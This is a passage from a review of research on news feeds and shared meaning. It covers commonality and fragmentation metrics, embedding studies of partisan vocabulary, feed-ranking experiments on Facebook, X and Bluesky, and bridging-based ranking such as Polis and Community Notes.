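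No fragmentation score is too high or too low in itself. *RADio*, an extended version of the work (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024), relates the measure to rival ideas of democracy. Under a liberal view, in which people know best what they need, a great deal of fragmentation is acceptable. Under a participatory view, fragmentation should be much lower, because citizens have to know about important events before they can take part. Newsrooms that want less fragmentation have some ways to reduce it. *D-RDW* (2025) compared news recommenders and found that its own system, designed for diversity, was among the least fragmenting. So was one of the click-predicting systems from the MSN comparison, after the researchers reordered its output.

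### Familiar to everyone

Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, started from public broadcasters such as the BBC, which try to give a whole population some experiences in common, including experiences that most people would not have picked for themselves. Under their proposal, editors who answer to a knowledgeable community choose categories that deserve to be better known, such as films by women or films from West Africa. The measure then estimates how familiar each user will become with a category *g*:

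F(u, g) = Σᵢ (1 − γ)γⁱ⁻¹ R(u, i, g)

Here R(u, i, g) is the share of the category's items that appear in the first *i* places of the user's list. The factor in front of it is the probability that she stops at place *i*, and γ, between 0 and 1, stands for her patience. Commonality multiplies the results for all *m* users:

C(g) = F(1, g) × F(2, g) × … × F(m, g)

Most measures of recommenders average over users, so one enthusiast can make up for several people who saw nothing. Commonality instead multiplies the users' familiarity scores, so a single user with no familiarity brings it to zero. If four users each have a familiarity of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the commonality is 0.0625. If two have 0.8 and two have 0.2, the average is still 0.5 but the commonality drops to about 0.026.

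Commonality detects people who are left out of a subject, but it doesn't measure whether the others know the same part of it. The four readers in the town are an example. If their four stories form one category, local affairs, and everyone reads exactly two, each resident knows half of the category on both days. Commonality is therefore 0.0625 on both Monday and Tuesday, although the average overlap falls from 1 to 1/3.

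Fragmentation has roughly the opposite weakness, because a low score can hide a small group, such as families in temporary housing, who share no stories with the rest of the town. If 99 residents read identical stories and one reads entirely different ones, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs have nothing in common, and the score is 0.02. Commonality would be zero for the stories the other 99 had read.

An early result supported the idea that personalisation reduces what people have in common. Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, ranked about twenty film recommenders by how well they predicted users' tastes and again by commonality. The correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ) was −0.45. Leaving ties aside, this means that the better predictor had the lower commonality in about 72 per cent of pairs of systems.

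With the same measure of prediction, the 2023 paper got −0.21 for the same film ratings, 0.07 for books and 0.45 for music. The film result may have changed because the researchers first averaged commonality across categories and later combined the systems' ranks in each category. In music, the systems that predicted tastes better tended to give people more in common, so better prediction does not necessarily give people less in common. Ferraro and colleagues could also raise commonality by mixing works from the promoted categories into personalised lists, though accuracy gradually fell as they did so. All of these results come from stored ratings and listening records, so nobody knows whether listeners would have played the promoted songs.

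### Who builds the bubble?

The activist Eli Pariser used the phrase "filter bubble" for personalised selections that keep unfamiliar views out. Researchers have mostly tested whether people see their own political side, rather than how much they see in common. A town could have high common exposure and still be in a filter bubble. If all four residents read only the merger camp's account on Monday, their overlap is 1 and they are in the same bubble.

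*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the most detailed evidence, from Facebook during the 2020 American election. It found that the median adult user in the United States got 50.4 per cent of the content in their feed from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and 14.7 per cent from those on the other side. The rest came from sources that leaned neither way. These figures classify posts by source, not subject, so the 50.4 per cent includes family photographs posted by like-minded relatives. Only a small fraction of the posts concerned politics or news.

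González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, studied only political news, using aggregated data on 208 million users. Liberals and conservatives were highly segregated in the news that could have reached them through their friends, pages and groups. They were more segregated in the news the feed showed them, and more still in the news they reacted to. A substantial part of the news on Facebook had an exclusively conservative audience, with no equivalent on the liberal side.

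On a given day, the accounts people follow and their reactions to the news they see are their own choices, while the difference between available and displayed news comes from the ranking. Over longer periods, these causes mix, because a user's past clicks affect what the ranking shows her now, and she may have found some of the accounts she follows through the ranking. The Facebook comparison shows that much of the segregation existed before the feed selected anything on a given day, and that the selected news was more segregated than the available news. It therefore doesn't show how segregated users would have been if Facebook had never ranked their posts.

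Television is a useful comparison because viewers choose channels without a recommender system. Ding, Horning and Rho (2023), in *Same Words, Different Meanings*, cite a finding by Muise and colleagues that four times as many Americans were segregated by party through television as through online news. Television audiences were also several times more likely than online news audiences to keep to partisan news over time. A great deal of segregation can therefore occur without algorithmic ranking, though ranking may still add to it on a platform.

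None of this shows whether opposing audiences share topics. Supporters of the two camps at Mill Lane might follow different pages and still read about the same council vote. By comparing the claims people see, researchers can also study whether they hear the same things about a topic. Polimeno and colleagues report that Hada and colleagues measured how far social media users saw the same claims about what was wrong with immigration. According to Vrijenhoek and colleagues, Hada and colleagues also studied conversations about daylight saving time as a control, and found stronger effects for immigration.

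### Treating English as two languages

In *We Don't Speak the Same Language*, KhudaBukhsh, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) used a method from machine translation to test whether two political audiences use words differently. They collected 86.6 million comments by 6.5 million people on news videos from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News, MSNBC and One America News Network (OANN), a smaller conservative broadcaster. They assigned users to CNN or Fox according to which channel they commented on more, and treated the two sets of comments as if they were in different languages.

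The method relies on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software assigns to words so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The researchers trained one set of embeddings on comments by CNN's users and another on an equal quantity of comments by Fox's users. Since the two sets have no common scale, the researchers aligned them using words such as "the" and "of", which presumably mean the same to everyone. For each of the 5,000 most frequent other words in CNN's embeddings, they then found the word in Fox's with the most similar numbers and treated it as the translation. "Grape" should translate into "grape". When a word translates into a different word, the researchers call the two a misaligned pair.

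The similarity of two audiences is the share of words that translate into themselves. The researchers calculated it for 2020 with large sets of comments, and again with sets cut down to match the few comments available from OANN.

| Direction of translation, 2020 | Larger sets | Smaller sets |
|---|---|---|
| CNN to MSNBC | 94.2% | 62.0% |
| CNN to Fox News | 90.2% | 61.1% |
| Fox News to MSNBC | 88.7% | 53.2% |
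| Fox News to OANN | – | 52.7% |
| CNN to OANN | – | 42.2% |

The figures differ between the two columns because the embeddings were trained on different amounts of text, not because the commenters' English changed. Embeddings trained on less text are less reliable and fail to match more words with their counterparts. Neither 90 nor 61 per cent is therefore a reliable measure of how much vocabulary CNN and Fox audiences share. Comparisons within a column are safer, and in both columns CNN's commenters were closer to MSNBC's than to Fox's.

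Many misaligned pairs are also trivial. A random sample of 100 included 23 near-synonyms, such as "allegations" and "accusations", and three spelling errors. The more interesting pairs include "solar" with "fossil" and, between Fox and OANN, "mask" with "muzzle". When the researchers translated three-word phrases, they also found "black lives matter" paired with "all lives matter".

The most prominent pair is "democrats" with "republicans". The two words match because one audience wrote that Republicans were traitors and the other wrote that Democrats were. CNN's commenters don't use "democrats" to refer to Republicans, so the method treats a difference in loyalty as a difference in vocabulary. Both audiences had to understand "traitor" in much the same way for their accusations to mirror each other so closely. On Taylor's account, this would be a quarrel between people who share a language,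 like the two camps that accuse each other of betraying "the same start".

It can also miss a real difference in meaning. The officials and residents who understood "consultation" differently might both write that it opens in May and that everyone should respond to it. The word would then appear alongside the same words in both groups' writing, so it would translate into itself.

The method is still useful despite these faults, because it reduces 86 million comments, which nobody could read, to a few hundred pairs that a person can check. *Exploring Polarization of Users Behavior on Twitter* (2021) applied it to supporters and opponents of the 2019 protests in South America and again found that their language differed along ideological and political lines. The pairs are best used to choose which comments to read, since a person still has to decide whether the two groups disagree about a thing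 or mean different things by a word.

### The same word on two channels

Ding, Horning and Rho studied what broadcasters said instead of what audiences wrote. They took captions from CNN and Fox News between 2010 and 2020 and extracted 2.1 million turns of speech containing one of nine terms, among them "police", "immigration" and "health care". A language model called BERT gave each occurrence its own embedding, based on the words around it. For each term and year, they averaged the distance between every use on CNN and every use on Fox:

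SP = Σᵢ Σⱼ [1 − cos(cᵢ, fⱼ)] / (n₁n₂)

Here cᵢ and fⱼ are the embeddings of individual uses on the two channels, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of uses on each. When two embeddings point the same way, their cosine is 1 and the distance between them is 0.

The score for "police" rose from 0.119 in 2014 to 0.574 in 2020, the highest of any term. The score for "racism" rose from 0.095 to 0.289 over the same years. The scores for "immigration" and "health care" peaked earlier, in 2016 and 2018. Ding and colleagues conclude that by 2020 the channels used the same words in contexts that barely overlapped.

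This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the formula mixes the difference between the channels with the variety within each of them. Suppose that both channels use "police" half the time in reports of burglaries and half the time in reports of protests, and that these two uses have a cosine of 0. If uses on CNN are paired at random with uses on Fox, half the pairs have a distance of 0 and half have a distance of 1. The score is 0.5, although the channels use the word identically. American broadcasters covered the police in many more kinds of story after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, so part of the increase could reflect this greater variety on both channels. Subtracting the average distance between uses on the same channel would correct for this.

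The timing still fits other evidence that the two channels grew apart after 2016. If they did, ranked feeds can't be the only cause, because a television channel broadcasts the same words to all its viewers. Ding and colleagues also found that changes in the language used on television helped to predict later changes in the language of people replying to the two channels on Twitter, and vice versa. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it doesn't establish that one medium influenced the other. For example, a shocking event could change presenters' language the same day and Twitter users' language over the following week.

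### Missed interactions

Marin and Vică (2024), in *Hic sunt leones*, give a philosophical account of what happens when people who use the same words differently meet, which counting words can't show. They rely on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a language game, in which words get their meaning from what a community does with them. For example, members of the Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets used "diamond hands" to tell one another they were holding on to their shares. In January 2021 Elon Musk posted a link to the forum, and outsiders began to use its slang in conversations that had nothing to do with shares. Newcomers to the forum could learn the game from its members, but people who came across the phrase elsewhere had no such help.

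Marin and Vică argue that misunderstandings are worse on large platforms than offline because people often get no reaction to what they do, or several conflicting ones. If a stranger in the street tries to hug someone and she steps back, her reaction completes the exchange. He learns that the gesture was unwelcome, and so learns something about the norms they share. When the singer Adele posted a photograph online after losing weight, she received both praise and fury and could treat either as the general opinion. The furious commenters never found out whether other people thought they had gone too far. Marin and Vică call these exchanges incomplete, or missed, interactions. They think much online rudeness results from people talking past each other, rather than causing it.

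The man with the rude posts can tell from forty likes that people approved, but not whether the parents he was answering understood him as he intended. If the likes came from his own side, he may even conclude that his meaning was obvious.

The account is less convincing as a general theory of rudeness. Marin and Vică acknowledge that some people know others object to what they do, such as a pickpocket, who doesn't need the norm explained. The stranger who sneers about free childcare may be in the same position. Because Marin and Vică rely on chosen examples, they also can't estimate what proportion of hostile exchanges begin in a misunderstanding. Researchers could do so by asking both parties separately, soon after an exchange, what the first post had meant.

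If Marin and Vică are right, common exposure separates words from the people who know how to use them. A ranking that shows a post to people far from its author's circle increases the overlap between their feeds and lowers fragmentation, but the new readers may not know what the words mean within that circle. Suppose the parents of disabled children at Mill Lane begin to call the upper classrooms "the attic", as a bitter joke among themselves. If the platform shows one of their posts to the whole town, everyone will have seen the same story, but half the town may not recognise the joke and may think the parents are complaining about storage.

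Marin and Vică propose that platforms help users tell which community a post comes from and what rules apply there, rather than keep communities apart. They contrast Reddit, where forums often pin their rules to the top of the page and moderators enforce them, with platforms such as Instagram and Twitter, where posts spread without that context. They also want designers to let communities develop their own rules and moderation instead of imposing one set of norms on everyone. A note explaining "the attic" might be enough in this case, although a joke that needs explaining is probably less useful to the people who made it.

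### Seeing a story and knowing that others saw it

Even a perfect overlap score wouldn't show whether people know what they share, which is part of what makes a meaning common in Taylor's sense. On Monday all four residents read about the school and the roof, but each may have read alone and supposed that nobody else was interested. Fragmentation and commonality would give the same scores whether or not the residents knew what they shared. Someone who reads the front page of the town's newspaper can assume that her neighbours have seen it too, but she can't assume this about a post in her personalised feed. The platform may show that 40,000 people have viewed the post, but not whether the woman across the road is one of them. To find out whether people know what they share, researchers would have to ask them which stories they think their neighbours have heard of and compare the guesses with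 the truth.

None of the studies described here changed a ranking and then measured shared meaning. The measurements of fragmentation and commonality come from stored data, and the studies of language observed what people wrote or said. Nyhan and colleagues changed what some Facebook users saw in 2020, but they measured political attitudes. Engagement ranking may have increased the differences in what people mean by the same words, reduced them or had no effect on them.

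An experiment could test whether a feed's ranking affects which topics and meanings people share, but it would have to assign rankings to whole towns rather than single users. Changing only one resident's feed may move that person away from their neighbours, even if the same ranking would have brought the town together had everyone received it. After some months, researchers could ask people in each town which local stories they had heard of and which they believed others had heard of. They could also ask what the council had committed to by announcing a consultation, then show the answers to councillors and to residents of both camps and ask whether the answers matched what they had meant.

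## Experiments that change people's feeds

The best-known experiments on feeds have changed them for individuals rather than whole towns, which are hard to recruit. Researchers assign the feeds at random, so the groups are alike on average at the start, and a clear difference between them at the end is probably due to the feed.

Most of these experiments measure political attitudes, usually affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing political group rather than disagreement with its policies. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their opponents from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

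### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

During the 2020 American presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a series of experiments. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them. A random group of consenting users got a chronological feed from late September to late December, while a comparison group kept the ranked feed.

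Guess and colleagues report that people switched to a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their attitudes changed little, and surveys between two weeks and three months after the switch showed no significant effect on affective polarisation.

A chronological feed shows people more politics as well as less incivility than a ranked feed. If more politics makes people cooler towards their opponents and less incivility makes them warmer, the two effects could cancel, and the average would show no change.

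Other experiments in the series made narrower changes and also found little effect. The host of the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess, summarises two in which users saw fewer posts from politically like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. Neither change affected political attitudes. In July 2026 the collaboration published another study, in which removing content from untrustworthy sources did not measurably change users' beliefs. Most users had rarely seen such content anyway, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an article by a misinformation researcher who worries that platforms will use the result to exonerate themselves.

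Most users seldom see the content, so removing it can't change much for them, which partly explains the result. Removing it could still have a large effect on the few who see a lot of it. If 5 users in 100 saw a lot of it and each moved by 10 points on some scale when it disappeared, the average would move by half a point, which a survey could easily miss.

### Sixty-three emergency changes

Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's ranked feed, which Meta was changing during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, partly to hold back false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate set of Facebook data, they estimate that the share of news views from untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent from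 3 November 2020 until early March 2021, a period that covers more than half of the experiment.

The 2023 paper reported that the untrustworthy share of content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could account for nearly half of that gap. If, for example, the share was 10 per cent in the chronological feed, it was 5.9 per cent in the ranked feed. If the measures had cut the ranked figure by 24 per cent throughout the study, it would have been 7.8 per cent without them, still lower than in the chronological feed.

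This is only an indication, because the two teams measured slightly different things. Guess and colleagues classed posts as untrustworthy if they came from users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets. False claims may also have surged after the election, in which case the 24 per cent is an underestimate of the measures' effect.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caution is fair, but Bagchi and colleagues object that readers could not tell from it that the ranking had changed partway through the experiment. Researchers had registered the experiment's design in advance, but platforms do not have to register changes to their algorithms.

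The dispute also affects how to read the result on attitudes. Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*, by someone who helped write a leaked congressional memo, reports that the memo describes only 12 of the 63 measures and that the full list remains secret. Some of the 12 lowered the ranking of posts that Facebook's software judged likely to be hate speech. If the comparison group saw less hate speech than usual for several weeks, any harm that the ordinary ranking does to people's feelings about their opponents would have been harder to detect. The experiment is good evidence that a chronological feed did not improve attitudes compared with a ranked feed under emergency controls, but weaker evidence about Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month.

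### Switching X's ranking on and off

X offers users both a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could compare them without the company's permission. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users in the summer of 2023 and paid them to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, and 85 per cent of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

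Before the study, 76 per cent of participants had used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one that turned ranking on for some chronological-feed users and one that turned it off for some ranked-feed users. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who kept their original feed.

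| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the differences in the "switching on" column are statistically significant, and none in the other column is. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the shift in priorities, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. To avoid singling out chance results, Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction when people switched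 the ranking on.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation. Someone could come to care more about immigration and think worse of President Zelensky without becoming a Republican or disliking Democrats more. Most of the shift in opinion seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

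A browser extension recorded the first hundred posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the ranked feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collects expert reactions, including one from the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi. He argues that the ranking amplified highly engaging political posts, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. If so, a similar ranking might favour the left in another country. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership can't be the whole explanation.

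The extension also recorded a much larger change that has little to do with left and right. News organisations supplied 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 11 per cent in the ranked one, while political activists and entertainers supplied a larger share in the ranked feed. Cutting news outlets' share of posts by more than half could leave people less sure which stories their neighbours have heard of. But activists comment on the news too, and the researchers did not ask participants which stories they had heard of.

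### Why switching off did so little

Seven weeks without ranking did not move opinions back, although this might be expected if seven weeks with it can move them. A smaller sample does not explain this, since the half of the study that tested switching ranking off had about three times as many people as the other half.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry largely to people continuing to follow the same accounts after they leave the ranked feed. For example, someone who switches the ranking on may discover an activist and follow him, whereas a long-time user who switches it off already follows him and still sees his posts.

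The researchers checked this by looking at participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study, including those of people who had been using the ranked feed. These show what people would see if they turned the ranking off. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60 per cent) higher for people who had switched the ranking on than for those who had stayed with the chronological feed. There was no such difference between the groups before the study. Only 599 participants supplied feeds at the end, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

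The asymmetry might instead arise because people who reject the default and choose a chronological feed respond differently to whatever they see. In this study they were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for hard news. Weighting the two groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but researchers can't weight for a trait they did not measure, such as a wish to be in control. A direct test would put people on the ranked feed for some weeks, switch it off for everyone, and ask a random half to unfollow the accounts they had discovered there. If those accounts cause the effect, that half should move back towards where they started.

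Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some indirect support for this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. Deactivation removes both the ranking and the followed accounts, as the explanation requires. It also frees time for television, friends or sleep, any of which could have reduced polarisation.

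### Turning hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of content in X's ranked feed, whereas switching between feeds changes many things at once. *Science* published the work in 2025.

The researchers' browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes. These included animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. During a three-day baseline period, such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

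For the next seven days, the extension changed the feeds of randomly chosen participants in two parallel experiments, with 1,256 people in total. In one, it pushed hostile posts so far down that people saw 91 per cent fewer of them than the comparison group. In the other, it added an average of about eleven hostile posts a day that suited the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

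When people saw fewer hostile posts, their warmth towards the opposing party rose by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale (confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). When they saw more, it fell by 2.5 degrees (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because the two experiments had separate participants and the effects ran in opposite directions, as expected if the posts were responsible.

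In short surveys inside the feed, anger also changed by about five points out of 100 and sadness by about four, but these effects did not appear in the survey after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to at least three years of the long rise in partisan animosity in the United States. The comparison conveys the size of the effect but could mislead readers about how long it lasts, because they measured it the day after the intervention ended. Makin reports in *Scientific American* that an outside researcher said the effect might fade or build up over time.

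The experiment shows that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents, but it doesn't show that X's ranking selects these posts because they draw engagement. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, so ranking by engagement might increase hostility mainly by showing people more political posts. The question isn't settled, because Milli and colleagues' audit found more anger in Twitter's ranked feed, especially among political posts.

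### Three feeds on Bluesky

Researchers can alter or switch off a feed on X or Facebook, but they can't know exactly how the company ranks posts. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady, who had earlier studied how people learn from likes to express outrage, used Bluesky to compare three feeds with known rules. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the study, which appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

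Brady and his colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Meta, and the second was chronological. The third, which the team called a "diversified extremity" feed, gave less prominence to people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive exchanges more likely.

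Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. People who used it thought their network was more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed reduced exposure to outrage and toxicity relative to the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The diversified feed combined three changes, so it is unclear which of them helped.

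The researchers also measured how accurately people judged what others thought of toxic political posts, an outcome unusually close to shared meaning. People with the engagement feed judged less accurately, and people with the diversified feed judged more accurately. The engagement group underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, an error in a direction the team had not expected. At Mill Lane, a resident might scroll past the sneer about free childcare and conclude that the town finds this sort of thing normal, without knowing that most of her neighbours share her disgust.

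The study's engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared, according to Northwestern University. Piccardi and colleagues had also found no significant change in the number of posts or replies, or in time spent on X. The Bluesky result counts against the idea that a feed full of outrage quickly makes its readers write outraged posts themselves, though Bluesky's users lean left and eight weeks may be too short for habits to change.

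### Why the results differ

These experiments disagree less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues found no political effect when they took the ranking away from people who were used to it, and Gauthier and colleagues found the same on X. Gauthier and colleagues did find a political shift when people who had avoided X's ranking began to use it, but the Facebook experiment did not test that change.

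Only a small fraction of posts on Facebook in 2020 concerned politics or news, compared with about a third of the posts that Piccardi's participants saw on X. Piccardi and colleagues had excluded about a quarter of the people they screened because less than 5 per cent of the content in their feeds was political. A treatment that works on people who see a lot of politics during an election may have much less effect on the average person in a politically quiet month.

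The two results that are hardest to reconcile both come from X. Seven weeks of X's own ranking did not change affective polarisation, while seven days of Piccardi's reranking changed how warmly people felt towards the other party. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are rigid over short periods, but the feelings of Piccardi's participants changed in less time. The strength of the treatment might explain why hiding nine-tenths of hostile posts had an effect, but it explains the other experiment less well, because increasing hostile posts by less than a quarter also changed people's feelings.

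The effect may instead wear off as people get used to a feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested several rankings on 9,386 users for six months. Some were designed to favour posts that appeal across party lines. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. An effect of roughly the size Piccardi found can therefore last for months, at least while the altered ranking continues. That makes fading a less likely explanation, though the two studies used different rankings.

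A more mundane possibility is that the studies differed in their participants and measures. Piccardi's participants agreed to use X every day, while Gauthier's only had to be active several times a month. Piccardi measured warmth towards the other party on its own, while Gauthier's main measure combined affective polarisation with party identification, which is slower to change. Testing both treatments on one group of users, with the same questions, would show whether these differences are enough to explain the discrepancy.

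### Everyone else's feed stays the same

All of these experiments assigned feeds to individuals, which matters particularly for interpreting the null results on posting. Suppose a man who gets forty replies when he is rude joins the Bluesky study and receives the chronological feed. He reads fewer angry posts, but his followers are not in the study, so their feeds rank his posts as before and he still gets his forty replies. If people learn mainly from the responses to their own posts, such an experiment could find no effect on posting even if ranking has a large one.

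The same limit applies to attitudes, and a little notation makes it exact. Let *Y*(own, others) be the average warmth people feel towards their opponents, given their own feed and everyone else's, where R stands for ranked and C for chronological. On a platform where nearly everyone uses the ranked feed, an individual experiment estimates

*Y*(R, R) − *Y*(C, R)

The full effect of having ranking on the platform is *Y*(R, R) − *Y*(C, C), which equals

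[*Y*(R, R) − *Y*(C, R)] + [*Y*(C, R) − *Y*(C, C)]

The second bracket is the effect of other people's ranked feeds on someone whose own feed is not ranked, and the individual experiment does not estimate it. Suppose average warmth would be 40 degrees if nobody had a ranked feed. On a platform where most people have ranked feeds, it is 34 degrees among the few with chronological feeds and 33 among everyone else. An experiment would find an effect of −1 degree, although the full effect of ranking is −7.

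Milli and colleagues raise this point against the Facebook study, which could not capture changes in what users produce. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because people who post would have new incentives and partly because the rankings would also reach phone apps, which their extension could not. This is plausible but still a prediction, and the second bracket need not have the same sign as the first. If ranking spreads conservative posts across X, for instance, liberals may respond with posts of their own, which would also reach people with chronological feeds.

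Economists sometimes handle such spillovers by treating a larger share of people in some places than in others. A platform could give chronological feeds to a tenth of its users in some towns and to nine-tenths in others. Researchers would compare people with the same feed in the two kinds of town, and any difference would come from their neighbours' feeds.

### Did anyone answer?

The experiments produced much more evidence about attitudes than about discussion.

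| Experiment | Participants' attitudes | Participants' part in the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | No detectable change | Less activity with a chronological feed |
| Gauthier and colleagues | More conservative views after switching on, no change in party or affective polarisation | More conservative accounts followed after switching on |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Warmth towards opponents up or down by about 2 degrees | No significant change in the number of posts or replies |
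| Brady and colleagues | Network seemed more hostile with the engagement feed | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |

None of the outcomes in the right-hand column measures whether people responded to one another's reasons. Piccardi and colleagues counted replies, but a count doesn't distinguish objections from insults. The diversified feed on Bluesky favoured constructive exchanges as part of the treatment, but the published results concern what people saw and believed. Software that detects reasoning in a single post can't establish whether the next person responded to that reasoning.

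Measuring this would be laborious but wouldn't require new technology. Readers who don't know which feed a participant had could read each reply with the post above it and mark whether the reply accepts, disputes or asks about a reason in that post. Suppose 15 per cent of replies do so under one ranking and 20 per cent under another. By the standard formula, a study would need about 900 replies from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more because one person's replies tend to resemble each other. Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments by their participants, so the data for such a study may already exist.

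Warmer feelings are a poor substitute for this measure, although they matter a lot in Mouffe's view of politics, in which opponents must at least accept each other as legitimate. Piccardi's reranking made people warmer by keeping the most hostile posts from both opponents and allies out of sight, which didn't require anyone to understand the other side better. If a feed went further and hid everything about Mill Lane, the two camps might get on better at the summer fair, but the council could close the school without either camp having answered the other.

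## Ranking for approval across opposing groups

A ranking could reward posts that people in both camps approve of, rather than only hide hostile ones. Ovadya and Luke Thorburn developed this idea. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) calls a system "bridging" to the extent that it increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, and so makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation.

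A ranking system can't observe understanding, so its designers need a sign of it that they can count. Ovadya and Thorburn think "diverse approval", where people who usually disagree both approve of an item, is particularly promising. They are more sceptical of simply showing people posts from the other side, because some research suggests that this can make relations worse.

Bridging-based ranking gives weight to signals such as approval from people in opposing groups. X's formula ranks the sneering post about free childcare higher because it is likely to draw angry replies. Those replies would not raise its rank in a system based on diverse approval, because the parents who wrote them did not approve of the post.

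### Mapping a town's opinions

Polis, an open-source program for consulting large groups, was an early use of the idea. Participants write short statements on a topic and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. As Ovadya and Thorburn explain, the software records these votes as 1, −1 and 0, which gives each participant a row of numbers. It then uses the rows to plot each participant as a point on a flat map, with people who voted alike close together, and sorts the points into two to five groups. Statements rank highest when they win agreement from people who differ on other statements.

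Suppose 80 of 100 participants want to keep Mill Lane and 20 want to merge the schools. In the keep camp, 90 per cent agree that the council has mismanaged its budget, as do 10 per cent of the merge camp, for a total of 74 people. In each camp, 70 per cent agree that the bus must be free if the schools merge, for a total of 70 people. Ranking by total agreement puts the budget statement first. A simple bridging rule, which ranks statements by their support in the less favourable camp, puts the bus statement first, with 70 per cent against 10 per cent for the budget statement.

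In 2015 the Taiwanese platform vTaiwan used Polis to survey opinion on the ride-hailing service UberX. reframe[Tech]'s *How algorithms can improve digital discourse*, a German guide to bridging, mentions this case but warns that Polis suits open questions better than yes-or-no ones and works less well where positions are already entrenched. "What should the town's children get from their schools?" would therefore suit Polis better than "Should Mill Lane close?"

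### How Community Notes scores a note

X uses bridging to choose which corrections to show on posts. Its Community Notes system began on Twitter in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone beneath the post only if raters who usually disagree have found it helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model behind this decision. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and "somewhat helpful" now counts as 0.5. The model predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

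μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is the individual rater's leniency, so praise from someone who praises everything counts for less. The factors fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The note's intercept, iₙ, is the helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. In the 2022 version, a note counted as helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

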